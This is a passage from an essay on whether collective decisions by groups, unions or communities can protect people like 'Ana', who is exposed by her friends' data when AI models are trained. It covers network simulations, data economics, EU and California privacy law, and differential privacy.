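The margin of error is widest when p is one half. With 10,000 volunteers, it is then 1.96 × 0.5/100, or about 0.98 percentage points. The size of the population hardly matters, so 10,000 people are about as informative for a country of 300 million as for one of 3 million. If all 400 members of the town's union had volunteered and then withdrew, the margin would grow from 0.98 to 1.00 percentage points. If half of the 10,000 withdrew, it would still be only 1.4 points.

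Fan and colleagues' experiments suggest that something similar happens with language models. They trained one model on the full corpus, another on a version without content blocked from crawlers, and a third on a version that also left out 1,158 news publishers. Average scores on ten tests of general knowledge were 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6, so the refusals made no meaningful difference. The models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the tests didn't measure whether they could infer anything about individuals. But the result is consistent with other sources replacing most of what any one group withholds.

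### When a group can withhold a pattern

The formula assumes that volunteers are a random sample, but people who share sensitive facts rarely are. If 30% of adults have had depression, and those adults are half as likely as others to volunteer, only about 18% of volunteers will have had it. The estimate will stay near 18% whether 10,000 people volunteer or ten million. Kyi and colleagues raise a similar concern about browser extensions that reject all tracking, because people who install them probably differ from people who don't.

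Biased volunteers are less of an obstacle than this suggests. If another survey shows who tends to refuse, a developer can correct for the bias. The women on Target's registry were not a random sample of pregnant customers, but their purchases still gave the company a rule it could use. Even a bad estimate may not protect anyone, because a company may act on it anyway. Mühlhoff counts even a wrong prediction about a person as a violation of privacy if it is made without their knowledge or against their will and could lead to unequal treatment.

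Small groups have a better chance of hiding a pattern. Suppose a religious community of 500 people has the pattern from the earlier calculation, in which a member's friend has a 20% chance of belonging too, compared with 3% for a non-member's friend. If the developer learns about one friend of each member, it can estimate the 20% to within about 3.5 percentage points. If 450 members refuse, the margin grows to about 11 points, but the developer can still tell that the figure is well above 3%. If 495 refuse, the developer learns very little from the five who remain, and there is about a one in three chance that none of their five friends belongs. The community can therefore hide the pattern only if almost every member refuses.

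Distinctive groups may also have data that outsiders can't replace. Nobody can learn how te reo Māori sounds from recordings of English, so Māori organisations that withhold new recordings have bargaining power. Medical sites seem to have some too. Fan and colleagues added text from medical sites that block crawlers to the later training of one model. Its score on a test of biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on a test of public health and science rose from 44.5 to 46.9. These gains are modest, and a model at an earlier stage of training showed no gain on the biomedical test.

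Withholding a pattern can also hurt the group itself, since doctors may need the same pattern to diagnose new patients.

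## Do collective decisions protect people outside the group?

A small group's refusal barely changes the general patterns a model can learn, but it might still hide facts about particular people, including some who had no part in the decision. Network scientists have tested this by simulating users who share data only with careful contacts. Economists have used prices to study who gains and loses when one person sells data that also describes someone else.

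### Distributed consent

Lovato and colleagues model distributed consent on a social network where each account has one of these settings:

- **Level 0:** the user shares with all contacts, and an outside app can take data directly from the account.
- **Level 1:** the user shares with all contacts, but outside apps can't get into the account.
- **Level 2:** the user shares only with contacts at level 1 or above.

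The pattern continues at higher levels, so a user at level 3 shares only with contacts at level 2 or above. Distributed consent starts at level 2, which the popular platforms didn't offer when Lovato and colleagues wrote their paper.

Suppose Dora is at level 2 and shares her posts with Emil, who is at level 1. Emil shares his with Finn, who is at level 0 and has installed a spying app. The observer behind the app reads Finn's account and sees Emil's posts in Finn's feed, one step away. With a second step, such as a statistical inference from what Emil can see, the observer reaches Dora. An observer limited to one step could not reach her, because nobody at level 0 receives her data. In general, users are safe if their level is higher than the number of steps the observer can take. Lovato and colleagues tested level 2 against a two-step observer, so the setting did not guarantee anyone's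 safety.

They ran the simulation on the friendship networks of 95 American colleges, copied from Facebook in September 2005. They assumed, from earlier research into students' privacy settings, that one third of users care enough about privacy to change the default and the rest stay at level 0. They then moved more and more of that third from level 1 to level 2. The observer started by taking over a random 1% of the level-0 accounts in a strong attack, or 0.05% in a modest one.

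| | Strong attack | Modest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts taken over, on a network of 10,000 users | 67 | About 3 |
| Share of all accounts observed under default settings | 90–100% | About 50% |
| Share of all accounts observed when a third of all users adopt level 2 | Slightly over half | About a quarter |

Against the strong attack, a few adopters make almost no difference, because the observer can reach most of them through some less careful contact. The observed share starts to fall sharply when about one in five of all users has adopted level 2. By then, many unobserved accounts are connected to one another, so their owners can still use the network to communicate. (Lovato and colleagues also say that a large group of this kind appears when about a quarter of the privacy-minded users adopt, which would be only 8% of all users. The exact threshold is therefore unclear.)

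When the whole privacy-minded third adopts level 2, close to half of all accounts escape the strong attack. With nobody left at level 1, adopters share only with one another under the model's rules, so the observer can't reach any of them. Adopters make up 33% of all accounts, so the other protected accounts, around 15% of the total, must belong to people who never changed the default.

Those people benefit because the observer can no longer reach them through adopters. Lovato and colleagues call this "herd privacy", by analogy with herd immunity. But the people protected this way, 15% of all accounts, are only about one in five of the non-adopters. The rest are still exposed, because one observed contact is enough to expose a person and most people at level 0 have many contacts who are also at level 0. Herd privacy was considerably stronger against the modest attack.

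With this protection, adopters lose much of their audience. On average, two thirds of their contacts are at level 0 and stop receiving their posts, which blocks about 22% of the data flow on the whole network (one third of users times two thirds of their contacts). The simulation assigned settings at random, though. If careful people tend to befriend one another, Dora would lose fewer readers but also protect fewer careless people.

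The scheme does much worse when people use more than one platform. Lovato and colleagues duplicated each network to represent a second platform and let the observer move freely between the two. This time the observer took over 0.25% of the level-0 accounts. If people choose their settings separately on each platform, someone at level 2 on one platform is more likely than not to be at level 0 on the other, where the observer can find them.

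Lovato and colleagues propose a "consent passport", which would apply a person's minimum settings on every platform they join. Even when half of the people using distributed consent had a passport, no large protected group formed. The benefits began to show at 90%. The share of users protected exceeded the share of data flow blocked only when at least 95% had a passport. Companies that compete for users would have to cooperate closely to get near that figure.

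### Pages that are already public

Ana has no account, so she isn't in the simulation. Her friends could still help her by adopting level 2, which would make it harder for an outside app to read what they write about her. But Lovato and colleagues limit their argument to information that isn't public, and a web-scale training corpus consists mostly of pages that anyone could open.

If nine of Ana's friends restrict their posts but the tenth writes about her seizures on a public blog, a crawler can collect that fact without taking over an account or working through a chain of contacts. The ordinary level-1 setting might have been enough for the nine, because it already keeps posts off the open web. Distributed consent adds protection mainly against apps and intruders that get in through a contact's account.

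In the model, the platform also isn't an observer. A platform stores posts at every level, and nothing in the scheme stops it from training an AI model on them. Because a privacy setting can't prevent this, users would need a separate promise from the platform, which a union could bargain for.

### Why one person's data makes another's cheaper

Economists call the effect of one person's data decision on someone else an externality, or spillover. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) studies how this externality affects the price of data when a platform can offer people money or a free service in exchange for their data.

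Take a trait such as appetite for financial risk, scored so that it follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that Dora's and Ana's scores have a correlation of 0.8. (This is much higher than one would expect for most friends, but it makes the effect easy to see.) A company that knows nothing about Ana guesses 0, and its expected squared error is 1. If Dora sells the company her score, D, it can do better:

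best guess of Ana's score = 0.8 × D

remaining squared error = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36

Dora's data reduces the uncertainty about Ana, measured by squared error, by 64%, from 1 to 0.36. The typical error is the square root of the squared error, so it falls by only 40%, from 1 to 0.6.

Now suppose Ana would want €100 to reveal her score to a company that knew nothing about her, and that her loss is proportional to the uncertainty removed. Once Dora has sold her score, Ana has lost €64 worth of privacy without being paid. Keeping her own score secret protects only the remaining 36%, so she would sell it for €36. If Dora values her privacy equally and expects Ana to sell, she will also accept €36. The company can then buy both scores for €72, less than the €100 it would have had to pay for one alone.

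The effect is smaller in Acemoglu and colleagues' own model, where each person's data is a noisy measure of the trait. With the same correlation and their level of noise, Ana's price would fall from €50 to about €28.

A low price for data is therefore poor evidence that people don't value their privacy. Users may ask little for their posts because other people have already revealed most of what those posts would show about them.

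Selling data does the most damage when people who care little about privacy resemble people who care a lot. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with two communities of ten people. Members of the first value their privacy at 90% of what the information is worth to the platform, so they sell. If members of the second value theirs at five times what the information is worth to the platform, one of the paper's general results implies that a correlation of just 0.08 between people in different communities is enough for total losses to exceed total gains, including the platform's. Competition between platforms doesn't reliably fix this and can make it worse.

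*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) adds an intermediary that buys data from consumers and sells it to a firm that sets prices. The intermediary has to pay each consumer only for the harm that her own data adds, given what everyone else's data already reveals. If it removes names and sells only market-level information, one more person's data adds very little in a large market. As the number of consumers grows, each person's payment shrinks towards zero and the total paid stays below a fixed ceiling, while the intermediary's profit keeps growing.

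Payments don't vanish in this way if the data keeps names attached, because each record still reveals something no other record does. This suggests that a developer has little reason to pay any one person if it only wants general patterns, but must consider more carefully who is selling if it wants to know about Ana in particular. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that giving people control over their own data isn't enough to make the market work well.

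Spillovers can also be good for outsiders. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, patients try a new therapy while something else is affecting the health of all of them. No patient can tell from her own experience how much the therapy helped. The patients can identify the shared effect and subtract it by comparing their results. The intermediary can't profit from this exchange, so the market provides too little of it. A group may therefore harm outsiders by withholding medical data, just as it may by selling data about risky habits.

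### What a union counts

Bergemann and colleagues mention consumer unions as one remedy, which would take account of spillovers when bargaining with platforms. Suppose each member of the 400-member union in the earlier town loses €4 worth of privacy if all of them license their posts, but a member who expects the others to do so anyway loses only €1 more by joining in. If a developer approaches them one at a time and offers €3, each will accept and end up €1 worse off. The union would compare the €3 with the full €4 loss and refuse.

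The union has corrected a failure of individual consent. Its refusal also happens to protect outsiders, because the developer doesn't get the members' posts about them.

Now suppose the developer offers €10, and that the deal would cost each of the 560 outsiders €5 by making them easier to profile.

| | Number | Gain each | Loss each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 400 | €10 | €4 | +€2,400 |
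| Outsiders | 560 | €0 | €5 | −€2,800 |
| Everyone | 960 | | | −€400 |

The union accepts, which is the right decision for its members. It counts the €4 that members lose through one another's data, but its task doesn't require it to count the €5 that outsiders lose. Sharing the money more widely wouldn't cover everyone's losses, because the payments total €4,000 and the losses €4,400.

These totals leave out the developer's profit and any benefit to people who use the model. If together those exceeded €400, the deal might be worthwhile overall, but the outsiders would still be €2,800 worse off. A generous union could insist that the model not profile non-members, though it would probably have to accept a lower price.

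### Taxes and mediators

The standard economic remedy is a tax equal to the harm that a sale does to others. In the union's case, the tax would be €2,800, or €7 for each of the 400 members. A member who receives €10 would be €1 worse off after the tax and the loss of privacy, so the union would refuse any offer below €11 per member. If the developer offered more than that, the deal could go ahead and the tax would raise enough to compensate every outsider.

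But the harm varies from person to person, so someone who writes constantly about friends should pay more tax than someone who posts only photographs of birds. Acemoglu and colleagues show that personalised taxes could produce the best possible outcome in their model, but call them impractical because the authority would need to know how much each person's data reveals about everyone else and how much everyone minds.

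A uniform tax requires less information. If selling data does more harm than good overall, a tax high enough to end all sales is an improvement. Otherwise, it may prevent useful sales along with harmful ones. Bergemann and colleagues discuss a tax on targeted advertising, which would fall on the use of data instead of its collection, but they expect the same drawback.

Acemoglu and colleagues prefer a mediator, who would collect everyone's data and remove whatever it reveals about people who don't want to share. In the example of Dora and Ana, the mediator would give the company this figure in place of Dora's score:

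Dora's score − 0.8 × Ana's score

It is uncorrelated with Ana's score, so the company learns nothing about her from it. In the model, a market with such a mediator is never worse overall than no market.

Ana would have to give the mediator the score she wanted to protect, because the mediator has to know it to remove it. The scheme therefore works only if the mediator is completely trustworthy, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest a more practical version that uses averages for classes of users, which would need less detail about Ana but protect her less precisely.

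The mediator also makes Dora's data less useful. Acemoglu and colleagues' claim that the platform would learn as much as before about the people who do share can't be true in this example, because anything that fully revealed Dora's score would also remove 64% of the uncertainty about Ana's. The adjusted figure removes only 36% of the uncertainty about Dora's score. A developer would presumably pay less for it, so someone still bears the cost of protecting Ana.

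It is also hard to see how a mediator could do this with ordinary writing. A trait score is a single number, and the model assumes that the correlations, or at least their probabilities, are known. But there is no agreed list of the people a blog post reveals something about.

Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest letting people decide whether companies may use other people's data to target them with advertisements or tailor services to them. This would give Ana a say over how a company treats her without giving her a veto over what Dora shares. It would do little to protect her from a stranger who asks a chatbot about her.

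A more recent paper, *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026), models a firm that can disclose its customers' data to a second firm, which then sets prices. The first firm ignores how disclosure affects the prices paid by similar customers. The harm is greatest for customers whom the new information pushes just over a pricing threshold. Sun still finds that consent works better than either limiting data collection or leaving firms alone. However, consent can leave some of these spillovers onto other customers uncorrected.

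### Do people consider the losses of others?

The union example assumes that members care only about themselves. In *Keep them out of It!* (2025), Tim Friehe, Leonie Gerhards and Franziska Weber tested a version of this assumption in a large online experiment. They asked participants how much money they would accept to disclose personal data. In some cases, disclosure could also compromise another participant's privacy and raise the price that person was charged.

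People only partly took harm to a peer into account. According to King's Business School's *People less willing to share personal data when it risks others' privacy* (2025), they asked for about €0.60 more on average to share their data when doing so created an expected loss of €2 for a peer. They asked for about the same amount whether the harm was certain or had a 50% chance of happening. The researchers think people were following a moral rule about others' privacy rather than weighing costs against benefits.

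An extra €0.60 for a €2 loss means participants counted other people's losses at roughly 30% of their value. If the union's members did the same, they would count the outsiders' €2,800 loss as €840 and still accept a deal that earned them €2,400. They would refuse only if they counted the loss at more than about 86% of its value. The comparison is rough because the participants were deciding about one peer, while the members would be deciding about 560 people, many of whom they had never met.

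The experiment also tested two ways of changing people's minds. Asking participants to reflect on what behaviour was appropriate reduced their willingness to sell by 10% to 12.5%. A union could easily put such a question on its ballot. Telling participants what a peer had decided influenced 27% of them and, on average, made people more willing to disclose, which is a reason for the union to keep votes secret until all members have voted.

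## Does data protection law accept a group's consent?

A data union can bargain over its members' losses, but European law doesn't let a majority of them consent for the rest. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of the wishes of the person the data is about. It lets parents consent to an online service's use of a young child's data, but it doesn't let a majority consent for a capable adult.

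When Ana's friends vote on licensing their posts, Dora's yes might count as her own consent if the ballot describes the use precisely. Emil votes no, so his vote isn't consent. Even if he promised on joining to accept majority decisions, the GDPR would let him withdraw his consent at any time. Neither of them can consent for Ana, who is a data subject of any post that describes her.

Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. In case C-184/20 in 2022, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, called the list of grounds exhaustive, so a developer can't add "approved by an assembly" to it. A legislature could use another ground by giving an assembly a public task in law, but the CJEU requires such a law to serve a public interest and be proportionate. In the same case, it found that a Lithuanian transparency law went too far, much as Iceland's court had found fault with the health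 database.

Collective agreements at work are the closest thing to group consent in data protection law. The GDPR lets employers and employee representatives use them to set rules for staff data, and these rules can cover an employee who opposed them. In December 2024, however, the CJEU ruled in case C-65/23 that such agreements must meet the GDPR's ordinary conditions, including a valid legal ground. Employee representatives can therefore add more detailed rules, but they can't waive a colleague's protection under the GDPR.

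### The ground developers usually rely on

Developers who train on web-scale corpora mostly rely on the legal ground of legitimate interests, which does not require anyone's consent. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains how the three-step test for this ground applies to AI.

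The developer must first identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real, such as building a chatbot to assist users. It must then show that the processing is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work and the amount of personal data is proportionate. Finally, it must check that the data subjects' interests and rights don't override that interest.

The third step depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. The EDPB's factors include whether the data was public, whether the person has any relationship with the developer, and whether she knows that her data is online. Most of these favour Ana. She has no account and no relationship with the developer, and she may never have seen the post about her. Dora wrote the post on a public page, so she could more easily have expected a crawler to find it.

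A group's decision could have some legal weight here. For risky processing, the GDPR requires organisations to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate". If an assembly that included non-users approved a plan with strict conditions, a developer could cite the conditions as safeguards and the approval as evidence of what people expect. A regulator could still find the plan unlawful, and the approval wouldn't show what Ana herself expected.

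### A named person and an inferred fact

Suppose Dora writes on a public blog that Ana has epilepsy. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, but in 2003 the CJEU held that an earlier version of this exemption didn't cover Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish volunteer who had posted details about her colleagues on the open web. She had written that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time for medical reasons, which the court treated as health data. Dora's post is very similar. Whether or not the exemption covers Dora, a company that copies her post is using Ana's personal data.

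Because the company got the data from someone else, it must normally tell Ana within a month what it holds and why. The GDPR waives this duty where telling her would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, as long as the company takes other steps, such as publishing the information. A developer with billions of documents will almost certainly rely on that exception, which would leave Ana to find out about the training from a notice on the website of a company she has never dealt with.

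She can also object for reasons connected with her own situation, and the developer must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh hers. How an employer might react to her epilepsy would be a good reason. But she has to know about the post to object, and the GDPR doesn't require a developer to collect extra data just to identify her. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a legal commentary, adds that the right to object becomes largely theoretical after training.

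If nobody has stated the fact about Ana, a developer who trains on her friends' posts about their own lives is processing their personal data but generally not hers. An inference such as "Ana probably has epilepsy" is new personal data about her, even if it is wrong. Whoever produces or uses it needs a legal ground.

| | A post states the fact about Ana | A model infers it later |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a legal ground | The developer who copies the post | Whoever produces or uses the inference |
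| Who should inform her | The developer, though a public notice may be enough | Probably whoever uses the inference |
| What she can object to | The use of that post | The use of the inference, but not training on posts that aren't about her |

Whether data relates to a person can depend on why it was collected. In a 2017 case about exam scripts, the CJEU held that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. If an employer collects posts by ten of Ana's friends to find out whether she is ill, she can argue that the whole collection relates to her. That argument is much weaker against a developer who gathered the same posts along with billions of others. The law is therefore close to the moral view that the person who sets out to draw an inference bears most of the responsibility for it.

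### When ordinary data reveals something sensitive

The GDPR bans the use of certain kinds of data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Case C-184/20 concerned whether that ban covers facts nobody has stated.

Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The declarations named partners, close relatives and other people the official knew. A partner's name can reveal the sexual orientation of both people when it appears with the official's name, even though it isn't sensitive in itself. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court held that publishing data liable to disclose orientation indirectly counts as processing sensitive data. Wiggin, another law firm,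 explains that the judges thought a narrower reading would treat different types of sensitive data inconsistently.

The ruling also protected people who had made no declaration themselves. The CJEU noted that the law exposed people who were not public decision-makers, and thought it would be enough to publish "spouse" or "partner" with the relevant interests and omit the name. The equivalent for training corpora is to remove third parties' names from a document and keep the rest. This protects third parties less in a blog post whose readers know the writer.

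Two later rulings go further. In 2023 the CJEU held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether it concerns a platform's user or someone else. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them.

These rulings support Ana, but they don't establish how probable an inference must be to count as sensitive. In the earlier calculation, her friends' memberships put the chance that she belonged to a religious community at 76%, and leaving out two of those friends reduced it to 7%. A court might well treat the first figure as information about her religion. If it also treated every post that slightly shifts such an estimate as sensitive, the ban would cover almost all writing about friends. Judges will need to set a limit, and the purpose of the processing seems a better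 guide than the probability alone.

For facts in posts, the usual exception to the ban is for information the data subject has "manifestly made public". It covers Emil's post on an open forum about his own manic episode, but not Dora's post about Ana, because Ana didn't publish it. On a strict reading, one post like Dora's could make collecting the corpus that contains it unlawful.

### Meta's training and the people in its users' posts

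Meta tested these rules when it planned to train AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. It paused in June 2024 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, which then asked the EDPB for Opinion 28/2024. In May 2025 the Irish regulator said Meta had made improvements, including clearer notices, an easier objection form and measures to strip identifying details from the data. The regulator let the training go ahead and asked Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards worked.

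A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta's AI training plan. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive method that would work as well, and it gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private. Because the case was urgent, the court made a preliminary assessment without a full trial.

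The court also considered sensitive facts that users post about other people. It compared Meta with a search engine, which doesn't have to check every page in advance but must act when someone asks it to remove a link. It therefore held that the ban on using a third party's sensitive data takes effect only when that person asks for the data to be removed from the post or the training set.

This is a practical answer to the problem of the single post, but it puts the burden on the person least likely to know. The analogy is also imperfect, because Ana can't search a training set the way someone can search for her own name and find the link she wants removed. The 2023 ruling also weighs against this answer, since it held that a mixed set of data collected as a whole falls under the ban if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies.

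Meta's notices and objection form were mainly for account holders. Meta warned that it might still process information about people who objected or had no account, for example if they appeared in someone else's picture or caption. So Ana could not have every mention of her removed by objecting once, though her friends could each object and withhold their own posts.

### A model can be "anonymous" and still guess

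The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so developers have an incentive to argue that a finished model is anonymous. The EDPB says regulators should decide this case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people whose data trained it, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. This assessment must take into account all the means someone might reasonably use.

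This test is about the people in the training data. A model that has memorised Dora's sentence about Ana's epilepsy may fail it. But a model could pass and still infer Ana's condition from a group chat that a colleague pastes in, because that ability comes from general patterns. The GDPR would apply to the colleague's query and the answer, at least if he asked on behalf of an employer, but the ability to make the inference wouldn't make the model fail the test.

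The EDPB considers that if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later operation. If personal data remains in the model, another company that deploys it should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach.

The opinion leaves out several of the issues that matter most to outsiders. The board excluded sensitive data, profiling and automated decisions from its scope, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

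### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would have added Article 88c to the GDPR, confirming that developers can rely on legitimate interests for AI. A document from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, says the safeguards in the Commission's version included more transparency and an unconditional right to object, so Ana could have objected without giving reasons.

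Member states first opposed the article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that their latest compromise text rejected it, although the EU's data protection authorities had supported the idea if it came with safeguards. In September, industry groups complained in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that mentioning legitimate interests only in a recital, the explanatory part of a law, would leave businesses uncertain.

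The Council then again included a provision on AI training, now numbered 88bis, in the negotiating position it announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Austrian privacy group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that the provision presumes AI companies have an overriding legitimate interest, even in data about people who were never their customers. According to noyb, the text adds only a reference to rights and duties that would apply anyway, including the right to object in specific cases.

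noyb's claim that processing would be automatically lawful is probably too strong. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that training would still rest on the GDPR's existing legitimate-interests ground and that people could object. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, mentions a need to maintain appropriate safeguards and notes that the Council kept the current definition of personal data. A presumption in the company's favour would still make it harder for Ana to win the balancing test, the only step where having no link to the developer helps her.

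None of this was law in early December 2026. Parliament still had to agree its own position, which Rudl expected it to do in February, before it could negotiate with the Council. Its members had tabled many competing proposals, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy. Separate changes to the EU's AI Act have been in force since July 2026, but they didn't settle the GDPR question. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament backed those changes in June, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced final approval on 29 June.

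*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, supports Article 88c because the article would remove legal uncertainty and confirm that large-scale training doesn't always need consent. That is a reasonable argument for clarity, but clarity doesn't require a weaker right to object than the one the Commission proposed.

### Who can act for other people?

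European law gives organisations several ways to act for data subjects. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person ask a non-profit to complain or sue on her behalf and, where national law allows, to claim compensation. Member states may also let non-profits act without anyone's request, but not to claim compensation. EU consumer law lets approved bodies seek orders against unlawful practices without naming each affected consumer.

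The Cologne case was an action of this kind, brought by an association that didn't need a mandate from each user. In an earlier case against Meta, the CJEU held in 2022 that a consumer association doesn't have to identify the affected individuals in advance, and that naming a category or group can be enough. This is the closest the GDPR comes to letting an algorithmic group bring a claim.

In the town of 1,000 adults, a non-profit with mandates from the union's 400 members could seek compensation for those 400. An order to stop the training would protect all 960 people the model could profile, including the 360 non-users. So a non-profit can win protection for people who gave it no mandate, although it couldn't have consented for them.

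Two other European tools give collective bodies a role, but neither provides for group consent. Codes of conduct let associations of companies spell out how the GDPR applies in their industry, subject to a regulator's approval. The associations should consult data subjects where feasible, but they represent the companies. The Data Governance Act, in force since 2022, recognises data cooperatives and other intermediaries. A cooperative can advise its members and negotiate terms for them before they consent, but each member still consents personally. The Act contains no procedure for people outside the cooperative.

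The Omnibus would repeal that Act, listed as Regulation 2022/868 in the title of the Council of the EU's negotiating mandate. Repeal wouldn't necessarily end data cooperatives, because the plan, according to another Council text, is to consolidate five data laws into two, the GDPR and the Data Act.

In California, a consumer can appoint an authorised agent to ask companies to delete, disclose or stop selling the consumer's data. Companies can ask for proof of the agent's permission, so an agent for Dora has no power over data about Ana.

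| Tool | People who gave a mandate | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit under Article 80 | Can complain, sue and sometimes claim compensation | Can seek an order where national law allows, but not compensation |
| Industry code of conduct | Nobody gives a mandate | May benefit from the rules |
| Data cooperative | Can advise and negotiate, but members consent themselves | No power |
| California authorised agent | Can make requests | No power |

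Individual rights can still serve a group when many people use them together. A November 2026 article listed on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page describes how Uber drivers used GDPR access requests to defend their rights as workers. Uber held their data under their own names, so it was much easier to request than the scattered posts about Ana.

### Inferences in California, communities in India

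California's privacy law addresses inferences more explicitly than the GDPR does. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to profile a consumer's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or abilities. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can generally ask to see such inferences, even if the business drew them from public sources. An amendment that took effect in 2025 adds that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it.

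The same law exempts much public information, including what a consumer lawfully made available to the general public. It also exempts information made available by someone the consumer told, unless the consumer restricted it to a specific audience. If Ana told Dora about her epilepsy without asking her to keep it private, and Dora blogged about it, a business could argue that the post is exempt. Under the GDPR, the post would still be Ana's health data.

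California's right to deletion is narrower too, because it covers only data that a business collected from the consumer herself. Ana could ask a large company what profile it has inferred about her, but she couldn't use the deletion right to make it delete Dora's post. The law also lists who can consent for a consumer, and the list is limited to a legal guardian, a conservator or someone with power of attorney, which leaves out a union or a majority.

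India came closer to recognising groups. In 2020 a government-appointed committee chaired by Kris Gopalakrishnan proposed rules for non-personal data, including anonymised data about people. The rules would give communities the right to benefit from data about them and to limit the harm it causes. A public body or non-profit would act as the community's trustee and owe it a duty of care.

The committee defined a community broadly, as people bound by common interests and purposes who interact socially or economically, even if only online. That could include the bipolar forum where Emil posts, but not strangers who all work night shifts, take the same sleeping pill and use payday loans. The proposal was also largely about making companies share valuable data, so a trustee would have spent much of its time asking for access to it. India didn't adopt the proposal, and its 2023 data protection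 act covers only personal data.

### Should groups have a legal right?

The case for one starts with gaps in current law. The pattern linking those strangers to gambling isn't personal data until someone applies it to a person. Nikiforov (2024) observes in *Groups of Persons in the Proposed AI Act Amendments* that AI systems can affect people whose data is not in the dataset, and that rights that depend on consent therefore give them little protection. Even when a lender applies the pattern, each rejected applicant may lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, and may not know why the lender said no.

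The European Parliament tried to address this in its 2023 amendments to the draft AI Act, which would have counted "groups of persons" among those an AI system can affect and let them complain to a regulator. The final Act still refers to groups in several places. For example, it bans some systems that exploit a group's vulnerability and requires certain users of high-risk AI to assess the risks to groups. But only a natural or legal person can file a complaint, which includes a registered patients' association but not an algorithmic group.

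Nikiforov supports the idea of the amendments but notes that they didn't define a group, make clear how a company could explain a system's logic to each group, or specify how to obtain a remedy. These gaps are serious because a company can't answer a complaint from a group whose membership changes with every model update, and a court can't easily tell who should receive damages.

Critics can also point out that a group right might be used against members. If the forum's organisers held a right over everything written there about bipolar disorder, they could stop Emil from publishing his own story or license it over his objection. People might also become careless with their own data if they assumed a group was protecting them. A legislature can instead ban a harmful use outright, which protects everyone without having to define a group.

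Most of these objections are about giving groups control over data, and they have less force against a right to challenge its use. Courts already hear cases from consumer associations that don't speak for every consumer, and they can order a company to stop a practice without listing everyone the order protects. A legislature could extend that model to harmful patterns that fall outside the definition of personal data. A patients' association could then ask a court to stop a lender from using the sleeping-pill pattern, but it couldn't sell the lender permission to use it.

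## What can protect people who never agreed to anything?

A court that stops a lender from using the sleeping-pill pattern protects people who were never asked for permission. Other safeguards also work without consent, but many protect only the people who supplied the data, and Ana supplied none. Whether a safeguard helps her often depends on whether a post states the fact about her or someone infers it from other people's data.

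| Safeguard | A post states that Ana has epilepsy | Someone infers it from her friends' posts | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy in training | Helps if few pages mention it | Hardly helps | Developer |
| Removing names and relationships from the corpus | Helps if the software catches every copy | Helps a little | Dataset curator |
| Deleting the fact from a trained model | Helps unless the model can deduce it again | Doesn't help | Developer |
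| Friends editing their posts | Helps | Can help if they know what to edit | Each friend |
| Training a model to refuse | Helps with that model | Helps with that model | Developer |
| Rules against using the fact or inference | Help against the uses they cover | Help against the uses they cover | Legislature, regulators and courts |

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what a computation outputs. Developers usually achieve it by adding random noise, for example to the adjustments a model makes during training. For any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and any output o, a computation A must satisfy:

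Pr[A(D) = o] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) = o]

Here e is about 2.718, and a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. One of the two differing records can be blank, so the limit also covers a person's choice to stay out. When ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. If a model would give a certain answer once in 1,000 times without Dora's record, it can give that answer at most 1.65 times in 1,000 with it.

The limit is much looser for Ana's ten friends together. Comparing a database that has all their records with one that has none means applying the inequality ten times. For k records the limit is kε, which here is 5, and e⁵ is about 148. The same answer could therefore appear up to 148 times in 1,000. The real change may be far smaller, but the guarantee allows one this large. In the earlier calculation about Ana's religion, her friends' memberships multiplied the observer's odds by 77, which is within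 the limit of 148. Setting ε to 0.05 for each record would bring the limit for all ten back to 0.5, but the simplest methods would then need ten times as much noise.

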